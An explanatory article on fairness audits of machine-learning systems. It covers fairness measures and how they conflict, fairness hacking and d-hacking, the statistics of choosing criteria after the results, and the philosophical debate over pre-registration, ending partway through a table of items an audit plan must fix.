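# Pre-registering fairness hypotheses in machine-learning audits: revising criteria after a pilot and keeping an audit trail

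## Fairness audits, criteria and registration in advance

A fairness audit tests whether a system's outputs differ between groups of people in ways that count as unfair. The system may shortlist job applicants, score defendants for their risk of reoffending or rank patients by urgency. The groups are usually defined by traits that discrimination law protects, such as sex and race. The auditor needs a criterion, which combines a fairness measure with a rule that turns its value into a verdict. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, and the same system can pass on one and fail on another. Some auditors therefore pre-register their audits, which means they file a dated statement of their hypotheses, criteria and planned analysis before any results exist. Readers can then tell which choices came before the results.

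### What an audit tests, and who asks for one

Audit studies are older than machine learning. In an audit study, the researcher gives a real decision-maker cases that differ only in group membership. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered these studies in the 1970s to examine how the housing market treated minority buyers and renters. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 trained testers to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships, in pairs that differed in race or gender. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to get a callback.

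To audit a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a category such as "select" or "reject", auditors usually collect its decisions on real people, add what later happened to those people if they can find out, and compare the groups. A language model reads free text, so auditors can repeat something close to the résumé experiment on it. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five language models short descriptions of emergency patients and asked for an urgency level from 1 to 5. Nearly every description came in a female and a male version with the same complaint, vital signs and medications. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), an audit of language models that detect fake news, likewise varied only the speaker's gender.

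People can disagree about what such a pair measures. A name signals race or gender, but it may also signal social class or be less familiar, and critics raised both points against the résumé study. *Testing discrimination in practice* treats most audit studies as tests of blindness, i.e. whether the decision-maker uses the sensitive attribute directly. The matched pair holds constant information correlated with group membership, such as a person's neighbourhood, so a system could pass that test and still treat groups unequally by using this information.

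Researchers and journalists carry out some audits on their own initiative, and the law requires others. Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as a first in the nation, employers who use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *AEDT FAQ*, a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lists the minimum contents: selection or scoring rates, and the ratio between them, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law prescribes no action on the result, so an employer may keep using a tool that does badly. The state comptroller also called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, according to *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the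 law firm DLA Piper.

Passing an audit is also weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reported on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. More generally, according to the textbook chapter, no single test is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and nobody should treat a pass as a certificate of fairness.

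### Five measures

Take two groups, 1 and 2, and a system that selects some people and rejects others. Let s₁ and s₂ be the selection rates, i.e. the share of each group that the system selects. The demographic parity difference is the absolute gap between them:

DPD = |s₁ − s₂|

The selection-rate ratio divides the lower rate by the higher:

Ratio = min(s₁, s₂) / max(s₁, s₂)

New York's "impact ratio" is a measure of this kind. *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, connects a ratio of at least 0.8 with the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of disparate impact, which means that a practice burdens one group more than another, whatever its intent. The difference between two selection rates and their ratio can lead to different conclusions. Rates of 50 and 45 percent give a difference of 0.05 and a ratio of 0.90, while rates of 10 and 5 percent give the same difference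 but a ratio of 0.50.

Neither measure takes account of who deserved selection. The equalized odds gap does. Let the true positive rate (TPR) be the share of qualified people whom the system selects, and the false positive rate (FPR) the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Then:

Equalized odds gap = max(|TPR₁ − TPR₂|, |FPR₁ − FPR₂|)

The equalized odds condition comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro. A system satisfies it if its decision depends on a person's group only through the true outcome. To compute the gap, an auditor needs the true outcome or a proxy for it. Young and Matthews used the urgency level that hospital staff had assigned, so any bias in the staff's judgement also affects the measure.

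Many systems produce a score instead of a decision. For each score level k, let c₁(k) and c₂(k) be the shares of people with that score, in each group, for whom the predicted event really happened. The calibration gap is the largest difference at any level:

Calibration gap = maxₖ |c₁(k) − c₂(k)|

A calibration gap of zero means that a given score implies the same probability of the event for members of either group. In the triage audit, the event was hospital admission, and the calibration gap measured how admission rates differed between women and men to whom a model had given the same urgency level.

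The counterfactual flip rate belongs to audits with matched prompts. It is the share of matched cases in which changing only the person's group changes the output:

Flip rate = (pairs whose two outputs differ) / (all pairs)

Measuring the flip rate requires no true outcome, only the ability to query the system twice. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some pairs will differ even if the model ignores gender. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical language-model agents, states that with no group effect, the expected flip rate equals the rate at which repeated runs disagree, which it calls the floor. Auditors therefore have to compare the flip rate with that floor.

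The flip rate also doesn't measure which group a model favors. Suppose that in 100 pairs a model selects only the man 10 times and only the woman 10 times, and treats both alike in the other 80. The flip rate is 0.20 and the demographic parity difference is 0. Similarly, one of Young and Matthews' models changed its answer in 43.8 percent of pairs, while its demographic parity difference was 0.007. Auditors therefore often report flips together with group measures, as *Unequal Verdicts* does.

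### Where the criteria conflict

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 60 are qualified in group 1 and 30 in group 2. A classifier selects all the qualified applicants and no others. Its selection rates are 0.60 and 0.30, so the demographic parity difference is 0.30 and the selection ratio is 0.50, far below four-fifths. The true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so the equalized odds gap is 0. The classifier therefore fails an audit that uses demographic parity but passes one that uses equalized odds.

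Equalizing selection rates shifts the disparity to other measures. If the classifier selects 45 people from each group, taking qualified applicants first, it now turns away 15 of the 60 qualified applicants in group 1, which lowers the true positive rate to 0.75. In group 2 it selects all 30 qualified applicants and 15 of the 70 unqualified ones, which gives a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.21. Everyone selected from group 1 is qualified, compared with two-thirds of those selected from group 2. If we treat the decision as a score with two levels, the measures are as follows.

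| Measure | Selects exactly the qualified | Selects 45 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0.30 | 0 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.50 | 1 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 | 0.25 |
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0.33 |

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a general result about base rates, the share of each group for whom the outcome is positive. When base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within each group and also give both groups the same average score among positive cases and the same average score among negative cases. Demographic parity is stricter still. When base rates differ, it rules out equal calibration even for a perfect predictor, and for a yes-or-no outcome it also rules out equalized odds for any score that carries information about that outcome (*Classification*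 has the proofs).

The best-known public quarrel over a fairness audit turned on this. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Julia Angwin and colleagues found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied with a different criterion, predictive parity: among defendants with a high-risk rating, about the same share reoffended in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible and that, given the data, something like ProPublica's result had to follow from Northpointe's. For any group,

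FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the base rate, PPV the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score rates as low risk. In the data that ProPublica released, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. To see the size of the effect, set PPV at 0.60 and FNR at 0.35 for both groups (illustrative values, not those of COMPAS). The false positive rate is then 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.28 for white defendants. To close that gap, the developer would have to let PPV or FNR differ between the groups.

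The mathematics does not settle which criterion an auditor should use, and each has its critics. *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, but the carelessly chosen hires perform worse and give their group a poor record. Equalized odds uses the recorded outcome as the measure of merit, which is a mistake wherever the record reflects past injustice. Ordinary training tends to produce calibration with almost no extra effort, so requiring it may change very little. Reasonable people weigh these objections differently in hiring, lending and medicine. An auditor can therefore compute several measures, report whichever gives the result they want, and usually have a respectable argument for the choice. This practice is known as fairness hacking.

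### The vocabulary of registration

In an audit, a hypothesis is a claim about the system that the results could contradict, such as "Changing the applicant's name from a man's to a woman's alters the model's decision in more than 5 percent of pairs." "The model may be biased" is too vague, because no result would count against it. The 5 percent is a threshold, the value of a measure at which the verdict changes. Young and Matthews, for instance, treated a demographic parity difference below 0.05 as acceptable. Thresholds allow small deviations from a criterion, but this does not remove the conflict between criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that their theorem holds approximately, so a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

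A pilot is a small first run to check the design before the main test. It may show that the model does not follow the answer format, or that a measure barely varies. It also shows the auditor some results, which matters because an analysis is confirmatory if it tests what the auditor fixed in advance, and exploratory if the auditor chose it after seeing some of the results. Exploratory work often turns up a disparity nobody had thought to look for. The disparity may well be real, but the data that suggested it cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

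Pre-registration makes the distinction visible to outsiders. It is a dated, unalterable statement of hypotheses, criteria and analysis, made before the results exist. Plans change, and an amendment is a dated change to the registered plan, which the auditor records on making it. A deviation is any difference between the registered plan and what the auditor did, whether or not an amendment recorded it. Plans, runs, amendments and results, each with its date, together form the audit trail, from which an outsider can reconstruct the order of events. (The word "audit" does double duty here: the trail lets someone else audit the audit.)

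Young and Matthews' study shows why it matters whether a criterion is set before or after results are seen. One of their registered hypotheses used demographic parity to judge whether a change to the prompt reduced bias. A pilot on two models showed that both were already within the acceptable range, which left nothing for the prompts to improve. Young and Matthews then replaced the criterion with one based on flips and ran the remaining three models. They describe the revision as post hoc, so readers know which results came before the new criterion and which came after.

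### From clinical trials to machine learning

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), which concerns natural language processing, traces pre-registration to clinical trials. Psychologists turned to it during a crisis over results that other laboratories could not repeat. In 2012 the Open Science Collaboration began repeating 100 studies from three prestigious psychology journals. It reported in 2015 that only 36 percent of the repeats had given a statistically significant result in the original direction, and that the effects were on average about half as large. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), who recount this history for readers in AI policy in *Reproducibility*, value registration because it separates prediction from postdiction, in which a researcher forms a hypothesis to fit existing results and presents it as if it had come first. Websites such as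 OSF and AsPredicted now issue a time-stamped copy of a plan, which researchers may publish at once or keep private until they are ready.

Developers test a model on data held back during training to check that it has not merely memorised its examples. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this is not enough when researchers can still choose the outcome, the data filter or the metric after looking at performance. They cite work on predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model can predict whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts with close to 100 percent accuracy, largely because so few posts do, but a model predicting the number of re-posts explains only about 35 percent of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the accuracy figure and leave out the other result.

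In *Preregistration of machine learning research design. Against P-hacking*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2018) used "P-hacking" to mean selective reporting of performance metrics. The term plays on "p-hacking", the habit of trying analyses until one yields a statistically significant p-value. For example, if one metric gives 67 percent accuracy and another gives 98, a developer will be tempted to report only the second. Hildebrandt proposed that whoever puts a machine-learning application on the market should pre-register the research design behind it, including later updates, and suggested that product-safety law could make this compulsory. Her reason was as much legal as scientific, since people affected by a system could then contest its maker's claims about it and decisions that rest on it, including on grounds of discrimination. Her proposal places the duty on the developer,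 whereas in a fairness audit the auditor chooses the metric and would have to register it.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drew up questions for different kinds of language research and argued for registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers have results. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* points out that people use the word "preregistration" both for these reviewed plans and for plans that authors deposit without review. A deposited plan has a date, but nobody has necessarily checked whether its criteria are good.

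Hofman and colleagues adapted pre-registration to predictive modelling by splitting it into two forms. Researchers fill in the first before training a model, describing the question, the data and the metrics. They fill in the second before opening the test data, describing the finished model and recording any changes to their earlier answers in a separate field. The team tried the template with six doctoral students. An auditor who tests someone else's model doesn't train one, so has less need of the second form, but the field for changes serves the same purpose in an audit, especially after a pilot.

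Adoption of pre-registration has been slow. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams noted in 2025 that AI research venues did not require it, and described the conference workshops as small initiatives with few submissions.

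## How choosing a criterion after the results misleads

Suppose that a hiring system treats two groups alike, and an auditor tests it on five fairness measures. Each test has an error rate of 5 percent, which means that chance variation in the sample makes a system with no disparity fail 5 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, the system passes all five with probability 0.95⁵, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

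1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226

An auditor who reports a failed test whenever there is one, and omits the rest, will therefore call a fair system unfair 22.6 percent of the time. Readers who are told about only one test will think the risk was 5 percent.

Late choice does more damage when the system is unfair and the auditor would like it to pass. Take a system that fails each of five independent criteria with probability 0.7. If the auditor fixed one criterion in advance, the system passes 30 percent of the time. If the auditor picks the criterion afterwards, one good result out of five is enough:

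1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832

A test that would have caught 70 percent of such systems now catches 17 percent.

Both calculations assume independence, but auditors compute the measures from the same decisions about the same people, so the results are often correlated. If the five measures were perfectly correlated, the figures would fall back to 5 and 30 percent, the same as for a single measure. If the five results agree completely in half of all samples and are independent in the other half, the chance of a false alarm is 13.8 percent, and the unfair system passes at least one criterion 56.6 percent of the time. Some measures tend to give opposite results, which makes a misleading result more likely than it would be under independence. If a system fails each of two criteria half the time, it passes at least one of them in 75 percent of samples when they are independent, and in every sample when passing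 one means failing the other.

In ordinary p-hacking, the researcher nearly always wants a significant result. Audits can be biased in either direction, because a vendor gains from a pass and a critic with a story to publish or a lawsuit to support may gain from a failure. A reader who doesn't know which result the auditor wanted can't tell whether to correct for a bias toward passing or toward failing.

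Choosing the tolerance or the test data after seeing the results can mislead, just as choosing the measure can. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), a language model counts as fair if its estimated demographic parity gap is no larger than a tolerance τ, which the body commissioning the audit sets. If that body sets τ after seeing the estimate, it can choose the verdict by setting τ above or below the estimate. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that bias-mitigation methods that use language models looked fairer on samples of 512 cases with balanced groups and outcomes than on data with realistic proportions. Earlier favorable results may therefore depend on the balanced samples.

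The way an audit poses its question can change what it finds. In a benchmark on requests for charitable aid, language models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and they fixed their primary test before collecting any data. None of their 36 planned contrasts remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, 36 independent tests of unbiased models would have an 84 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. The models also favored whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was as large as any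 demographic effect in the study.

### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff (2023) named the practice in *Fairness Hacking* and described two variants. In intra-metric fairness hacking, the auditor uses a single measure but changes which groups are compared, adding or dropping attributes such as age or marital status until the result is favorable. Inter-metric fairness hacking means choosing among different measures for the same groups.

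To demonstrate selection among groups, they simulated 100 people and gave each of them 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. A hypothetical algorithm was right about 75 percent of the people. Nothing connected its errors to the attributes, so by design it was biased against nobody. How large a gap should we expect from luck? If two groups have rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is

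(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 50 people in each of an attribute's two groups and an error rate of 25 percent in both, the 95 percent interval for the gap in error rates extends 17 percentage points either way. About 5 percent of the attributes, or 50 of the 1,000, should therefore show a larger gap by chance. Meding and Hagendorff imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who each search the list for an attribute on which their own group did worse, and both find one. Someone who wants to defend the algorithm can just as easily point to the attributes with no gap.

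The Bonferroni correction, an old remedy for this problem, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, it widens the interval above to about 35 points either way. A real audit would never test 1,000 attributes, most of which would be irrelevant, but Meding and Hagendorff point out that the problem persists with fewer attributes and is worse with small samples.

To examine selection among measures, they compared the two groups of a single attribute on a dozen measures. When the algorithm was equally accurate for both groups, no measure showed a significant gap. They then made it 70 percentage points less accurate for one group. Three measures, including statistical parity (also called demographic parity), still showed no bias. Correcting for multiple tests does not help here, because none of the results is a fluke. A system can select the same share of two groups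 while making many more mistakes about one of them.

They repeated both exercises on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a data set on Americans' use of health care. Their classifier predicted how much care people would use, with 86.4 percent accuracy, and they compared groups on 134 binary attributes. The results for race, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Measure | Gap | 95% interval for a single test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
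|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity (true positive rates) | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant if race was the only attribute tested, but only the gap in statistical parity remains significant after correcting for tests of 134 attributes. The correction protects a vendor from a critic who searches many attributes for any disparity to report, but a vendor can also exploit it. An auditor with good reason to test race can add 133 attributes that nobody asked about, correct for all of them properly, and make two of the three gaps lose significance. The auditor therefore needs to set the list of groups in advance, whichever result they hope for.

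The choice of measure could reverse the direction of the finding. For race, eight of the twelve measures pointed to bias against Black people and four to bias against white people. For widowhood, two pointed to bias against widowed people and ten to bias against everyone else.

Meding and Hagendorff's best-known example is the COMPAS dispute, in which ProPublica and Northpointe judged the same risk score by different measures and reached opposite verdicts. They say they cannot assert deliberate hacking by either side, but the example does not depend on it. Each party had a serious argument for the measure that supported its position. A dated record would have let readers see whether each party had settled on its measure before computing it, but not which measure a court should prefer.

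### D-hacking, or shopping for a model

A developer can also keep the criterion fixed and try models until one meets it. Black, Gillis and Hall called this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, in their 2024 paper *D-Hacking*. They worried that the model with the smallest disparity on one sample might have achieved it by chance and not be the fairest.

The study used mortgage applications from Boston and a German data set of loan applicants, and randomly split each into a training part and a test part ten times. For every split, it trained four common types of classifier on the training part, using software meant to reduce the demographic disparity between men and women, and measured the disparity on the test part. The table gives each model's average over the ten splits and its result on the one split where logistic regression did best.

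| Model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, selected split | German credit, average | German credit, selected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61% | 12.79% | 8.92% | 6.27% |
| Logistic regression | 20.08% | 6.74% | 9.22% | 0.80% |
| Random forest | 9.47% | 10.92% | 8.59% | 3.59% |
| Support vector machine | 9.01% | 8.40% | 8.13% | 5.01% |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression had about twice the disparity of the other models on average, but the least on the selected split. A developer could show only that split and present the worst of the four models as the best. Readers could not have detected this from the model's accuracy, which was 92.3 percent on average and 92.6 percent on the selected split. The German example is weaker evidence that a bad model can look best, because the four models' average disparities are within about one percentage point of each other. It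 does show how much a measured disparity can fall by chance, in this case from 9.22 percent to 0.80 percent.

A model can also look fairest because of the population it was tested on. Black and colleagues trained models on applications from one county and tested them on a more rural part of the Boston area. The random forest looked fairest in the original county, with a disparity of 1.02 percent, but in the rural area its disparity was 5.94 percent, while the support vector machine's was 2.68 percent. More random splits of the original county's data would not have revealed this, because the applicants in the rural area were different.

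American courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is more than random variation, usually with evidence of statistical significance and a gap large enough to matter. Black and colleagues argue that a firm claiming its model is fair should face comparable scrutiny. They recommend that developers log every analysis they run before choosing a model, report exploratory analyses separately and register their fairness tests in advance.

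Searching among models can be legitimate, and the law can even encourage it. In the United States, a firm may be liable if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business equally well, so it has reason to train and compare many models. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested whether the reductions in disparity from such a search held up on data kept out of the search. On the Adult data set, which comes from the US census, they held up for every model and search method. On the German credit data, the reductions were not significant, partly because the sample was so small and partly because there was little disparity to remove. A firm searching in good faith could also pass over the model that later turned out to have the lowest disparity.

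*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when a firm may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The firm fixes its training procedure in advance, along with the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of another model. It then retrains repeatedly with fresh randomness, and after every round an algorithm computes an upper bound on the likely gain from one more model. When the bound falls below the minimum improvement, the firm can stop and show a court why. In tests on credit and housing data, each new model after about the sixtieth improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) place fairness hacking and d-hacking among several kinds of motivated selection and recommend pre-registration as one defense.

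These studies show that hacking is easy, but they don't measure how often vendors or critics do it. Much of it may be innocent, since a developer who tries ten splits and remembers the best one may never think of it as cheating.

### The argument that timing matters

The figures above describe many audits, but someone reading a single audit report wants to know whether this pass supports the claim that this system is fair. The argument for caring when the criterion was chosen is that a pass supports that claim only if an unfair system would probably have failed. Choosing the criterion after seeing the results makes a pass more likely, even for an unfair system, so the pass is weaker evidence of fairness.

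The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls the property in the first premise severity, and her Error Statistics blog post *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) applies it to registration. A claim passes a severe test when the method would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. In the example of the unfair system that fails each criterion with probability 0.7, a pass on a criterion fixed in advance has a severity of 0.70. A pass on the best of five has a severity of 0.17, even though the reported result may be identical.

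Severity also explains why some choices made after seeing the data are harmless. Mayo gives the example of searching a whole database for a match to a criminal's DNA. The investigators use the data to find a suspect, but a match with an innocent person is so improbable that the match is still good evidence. In another example, one could learn what make of car dented Mayo's 1976 Camaro by searching for a tail fin that fitted the dent perfectly, since hardly anything else could have left that shape.

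An audit can produce a finding so strong that it makes no practical difference whether anyone registered the hypothesis beforehand. Suppose an auditor who registered no hypothesis about military veterans checks 134 attributes and discovers that a system that selects half of all applicants has selected none of the 60 veterans. If selection were unrelated to veteran status and to anything correlated with it, the chance of such a result for any one attribute would be 0.5⁶⁰. Multiplying by 134 to account for the number of attributes checked still gives less than one in a quadrillion.

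The psychologist Daniël Lakens and several colleagues defend registration on the grounds that it lets other people evaluate how severe a test was, though it does not make the test severe. An auditor can still register a tolerance so generous that no system could fail, but registration lets everyone see that tolerance.

### Do the same data carry the same evidence?

Some statisticians reject the first premise. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data. It doesn't depend on what the researcher intended or would have done if the data had been different. Mayo quotes the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, who concluded from this that it doesn't matter whether someone thought of a hypothesis beforehand or introduced it to explain known effects.

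Suppose an audit tests five criteria, and that a fair system fails each one with probability 0.05 and an unfair system with probability 0.7, independently. Suppose also that the system passes one criterion and fails four. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of what the reader learned if the system is fair with its probability if the system is unfair.

| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio |
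|---|---|
| One pass, apparently the only test | 0.95 / 0.30, or 3.2 to 1 for "fair" |
| One pass, from an auditor who reports a pass whenever there is one | 1.00 / 0.83, or 1.2 to 1 for "fair" |
| All five results | about 12,000 to 1 for "unfair" |

A reader who has all five results can ignore when the auditor chose the headline criterion, because the ratio is the same either way. The harm comes from leaving out the other results. A reader who knows that the auditor selected which result to report can allow for this and will conclude that the reported pass is almost no evidence.

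The two schools disagree even when the auditor discloses everything. Suppose an auditor keeps sending prompts to a language model, checks the results after each batch, and stops as soon as the difference between men and women is significant. If the auditor continues long enough, this procedure will eventually find a significant difference even in an unbiased model. Followers of the likelihood principle hold that the final data mean exactly what they would have meant had the auditor planned that number of prompts from the start. Mayo replies that their measure of evidence may be unchanged, but the probability of reaching it in error has grown, and a measure that doesn't reflect this is a poor guide to whether the effect is real. Mayo also rejects the charge that such probabilities matter only in the long run, because the method did a poor job of separating a real effect from a spurious one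 in the case at hand. The likelihoodist Richard Royall concedes that the probability of misleading evidence is relevant to planning a study, but denies that it is relevant to interpreting the results.

For audits, the schools differ less in practice than in theory. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a Bayesian whom Mayo cites as an opponent on stopping rules, still promotes pre-registration. In Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, he grants that an ideal Bayesian robot with complete and unbiased data would not need it. But people cannot assign a prior probability to every hypothesis they might entertain, and once they have seen the data, the hypotheses that fit it seem more plausible to them than they would have before. People also have to rely on others' reports, which may leave out whole studies or relabel them as pilots. Readers of an audit paid for by a vendor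 are in much the same position.

### Judging the reasons instead of the date

Another group of critics, mostly psychologists, thinks the debate about timing distracts from the quality of the argument, and sees no reason to ask when someone thought of a good one. Wagenmakers was replying to an early version of *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, by Aba Szollosi and colleagues. The paper argues that a statistical test is informative to the extent that the statistical model matches a good theory, and that registration does nothing to improve a bad match. If a researcher registers a random guess and it comes true, that is no reason to think better of the guess. A follow-up by Donkin and Szollosi, *Unpacking the Disagreement*, adds that researchers can use existing data to test a late explanation rigorously if the explanation has implications beyond the result it was introduced to explain.

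Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, accept that a result cannot support a hypothesis if it is already one of the reasons for that hypothesis. But readers can detect this circularity by examining the stated reasons, without a date stamp. For example, an auditor who justifies equalized odds on the grounds that it gave the clearest picture of this system's fairness is referring to the result, whereas one who argues that qualified people should have equal chances is not. Rubin has similarly argued that when researchers form a hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as if it had come first, readers can still criticize the theory, the method and the statistics.

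*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (Rubin, 2025) disputes the severity argument. Defenders of registration often appeal to Karl Popper, but Popper measured severity differently from Mayo. His measure divides the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. That ratio has no term for how the researcher chose the hypothesis or the evidence. Popper relied on open criticism by rival scientists to deal with bias.

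Rubin also disputes the relevance of the arithmetic. Suppose a researcher registers three tests at a 5 percent error rate and reports only the significant one. Mayo's approach puts the true error rate at 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. Rubin replies that this figure applies to a claim about all three hypotheses together, and that if the researcher draws a conclusion about only one, the other two tests have no logical bearing on it and its error rate remains 5 percent.

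Whether reporting only one of five results misleads readers depends largely on how the verdict is worded. "The tool's selection rates differ by less than 0.05" describes one measure, and the calibration results don't affect whether it is true. But all five results are relevant to "The tool is fair", which is the claim vendors generally want to make, so a reader who sees only one of them has been misled.

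The ten splits in the d-hacking experiment are harder to reconcile with Rubin's view. All ten bear on one narrow claim, that logistic regression has a low disparity on mortgage data, and a reader would learn nothing about the nine unreported splits from the stated reasons for choosing logistic regression. Mayo similarly objects to Popper that, without an account of how the researcher selected the evidence, readers must rely on their own sense of what is believable and are apt to follow their prejudices. Rubin answers that criticism is collective, so different people's biases check each other. That works better in a science with many competing laboratories than for a hiring tool that one auditor examines once a year, using data that nobody else can see.

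Wagenmakers challenged Szollosi and colleagues to name a theory in psychology that uniquely determines which comparisons to make, and he didn't think they could. Fairness auditing is even further from having such a theory, because people can reasonably defend several incompatible measures. Where a law prescribes the measure and the groups, as New York's does for hiring tools, the auditor has less freedom, so pre-registration adds less.

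Rubin raises another objection that accepts Mayo's idea of severity for the sake of argument. Most advocates let researchers depart from a registered plan for good reasons, such as switching significance tests when the data violate an assumption of the planned one. But other samples would have prompted other departures, and nobody can say how many. The error rate of the whole procedure is therefore unknown, and Rubin concludes that readers can judge its severity no better than if there had been no plan. Lakens holds that peers can judge a departure by identifying the other defensible analyses open to the researcher and checking whether they give the same result. Rubin thinks this overlooks the analyses that other samples would have led to.

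The objection shows that a plan with room for changes can't guarantee an exact error rate. Such a plan still seems useful, since a reader who can see one documented change knows more than a reader who can't rule out fifty. Rubin also makes an exception for industrial quality control, where registration can help if the testers understand their procedure well, know the smallest effect that matters and can judge how serious each kind of error is. An auditor who checks a finished product against a tolerance is doing something close to quality control, although language models often respond to a new set of prompts in ways that no one foresaw.

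### When the criterion is also a value judgement

A fairness criterion contains both a prediction, such as "The selection rates will differ by less than 0.05," and a judgement that a difference of this kind and size is what matters in hiring. No selection rate can confirm or refute that judgement, so "this system is fair" is not simply a scientific hypothesis that is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it, although we have treated it as one so far. Meding and Hagendorff observe that the right test statistic in ordinary research depends on how the data are distributed, whereas demographic parity and predictive parity are equally valid from a purely statistical point of view. They suggest that auditors base their choice on a theory of justice or give priority to the people the decisions affect.

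Those who say that timing is irrelevant have a stronger case on this part of the criterion. If fairness requires equal treatment of qualified applicants, it requires that both before and after the audit. The severity argument is also harder to state here, because it depends on whether a false claim of fairness would probably have failed. The example with the probability of 0.7 relied on the assumption that the system was unfair, and people who disagree about the criterion may also disagree about whether the system is unfair.

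Most people who read an audit have no settled view on equalized odds, so they take the auditor's choice of measure as expert advice about which one fits the case. Suppose the auditor waits for the results and then argues for whichever measure the system passed, equalized odds or demographic parity. The argument in the report may be sound, but the auditor's choice is no evidence of which measure fits best. The reasoning about severity therefore applies to the auditor's advice as well as to the system's behavior. Choosing late is also unfair, like a teacher setting the pass mark after seeing the students' scores.

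Results can, however, give an auditor a good reason to reconsider values. The auditor may find that the recorded outcome, which equalized odds treats as the measure of merit, came from managers who marked women down. Keeping the criterion merely because it was registered would then be perverse, and Rubin warns that registration may make researchers cling to a plan despite good criticism. One way to tell a good reason from an excuse is to ask whether it would be equally strong if the audit had reached the opposite verdict. Biased records are a reason to distrust equalized odds whether the system passed or failed, while a vendor's disappointment is a reason only if the system failed.

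The auditor can also help by reporting the measurement separately from the judgement. For example, a reader with different values can use the statement "The tool met equalized odds within 0.05, and we chose that criterion after the tool had failed four others." Meding and Hagendorff similarly say that auditors who show every measure should explain why they dismissed the unfavorable ones.

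## Writing the hypotheses and thresholds before the first run

A registration restricts the auditor only where its wording has a single meaning. An auditor who registers "The model treats men and women equally" can still wait for the results before choosing the measure, the tolerance and the cases to exclude. The table lists each item a plan has to specify, with an example of wording that is too loose.

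| The plan must fix | Loose wording | What the auditor can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | "A leading chatbot" | The model, release and settings, any of which the vendor may change under the same name |
| Groups | "Applicants from different regions" | Which regions to compare, and whether to merge small ones |
| Unit of analysis | "1,000 responses" | Whether ten answers to one prompt count as ten observations or one |
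| Measure | "Similar error rates" | False positives or false negatives, and a difference or a ratio |
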